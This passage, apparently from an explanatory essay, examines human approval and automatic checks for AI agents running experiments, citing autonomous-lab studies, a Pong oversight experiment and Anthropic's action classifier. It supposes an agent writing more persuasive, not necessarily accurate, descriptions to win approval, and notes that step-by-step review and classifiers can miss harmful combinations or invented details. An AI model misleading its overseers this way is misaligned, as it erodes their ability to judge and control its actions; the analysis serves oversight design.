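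A limit on the number of measurements can change how an agent explores as well as how much. Liu and colleagues later tested the same agent under different limits, using stored results instead of new measurements. With tight limits, it typically found the best mixture at about its seventh measurement. In the single run where it could measure all 28 mixtures, it worked through them in order and found the best one at the 21st. One run is little evidence, but it suggests that a person who approves a generous limit may get a less selective search.

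Other laboratories rely more on automatic checks. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, OpenAI's GPT-5 designed experiments for a robotic laboratory run by Ginkgo Bioworks and cut the cost of making a protein by 40%. R&D World reports that before each experiment, software checked details such as the sample layout, the available chemicals and the volumes. These checks establish only that an experiment can run properly, so an unwise experiment can still pass them.

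*Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) proposes a simulation that would reject hazardous combinations of chemicals. After each run, experts would review a reconstruction showing video alongside the program's steps. Their corrections could prevent a mistake from recurring but would come too late to prevent the first one. *Safe-SDL* (2026) combines human oversight with automatic barriers and argues that both are necessary, because the AI models it considered had serious gaps in their knowledge of laboratory safety.

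### What a person can know in advance

An experiment is useful because its result is unknown, so the person approving it can't know the result either. Suppose the untried option in the two-option example has a 5% chance of being a trap, and the person has the same information as the agent. Asking for approval doesn't reduce that chance. It helps only if the person weighs the risk more carefully than the agent or knows something the agent doesn't.

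A person can often judge the worst case of an experiment without being able to predict its result. For example, a programmer may not know whether a new version of a database will work, but can see that the agent is testing it on a copy. Approval is therefore most useful for experiments whose possible damage is easy to see and contain.

Saunders and colleagues chose catastrophes that an overseer could prevent at the last moment. Their overseer could wait until the paddle was about to enter the forbidden zone and then move it away, which required no skill at *Pong*. Preventing the agent from losing a point would have been much harder, because the decisive mistake may come hundreds of frames earlier. A person who approves an agent's actions one at a time faces the same problem if each step looks harmless and only the combination does damage.

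The agent also supplies much of the information the person relies on. In Liu and colleagues' laboratory, the agent drafted the limits that the researcher approved. An agent that benefits from an experiment has a reason to make it look safe. Suppose the agent in the two-option example can ask only once, and a more persuasive description would raise the chance of approval from 50% to 90%. If the trial is worth 1.1, the more persuasive description is worth 0.44 to the agent, whether or not it is accurate.

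A penalty for refused proposals, as in the Atari experiments, would discourage some requests. But if the person approved 97% of them, the agent would expect to gain 0.97 × 1.1, or about 1.07, from each request, and the penalty would apply only 3% of the time. The penalty would have to exceed 35 before the agent stopped asking.

Anthropic's classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's attempted actions, so the agent can't persuade it with explanations. In Anthropic's tests, it made better judgments without them. However, it can't always tell where a detail in a command came from. If the agent tries to cancel a particular job, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or invented it. This is probably a bigger problem for experiments than for deletions, because a reviewer can often tell from the command alone what a deletion will do, but may need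 the agent's explanation to understand what an experiment is for.
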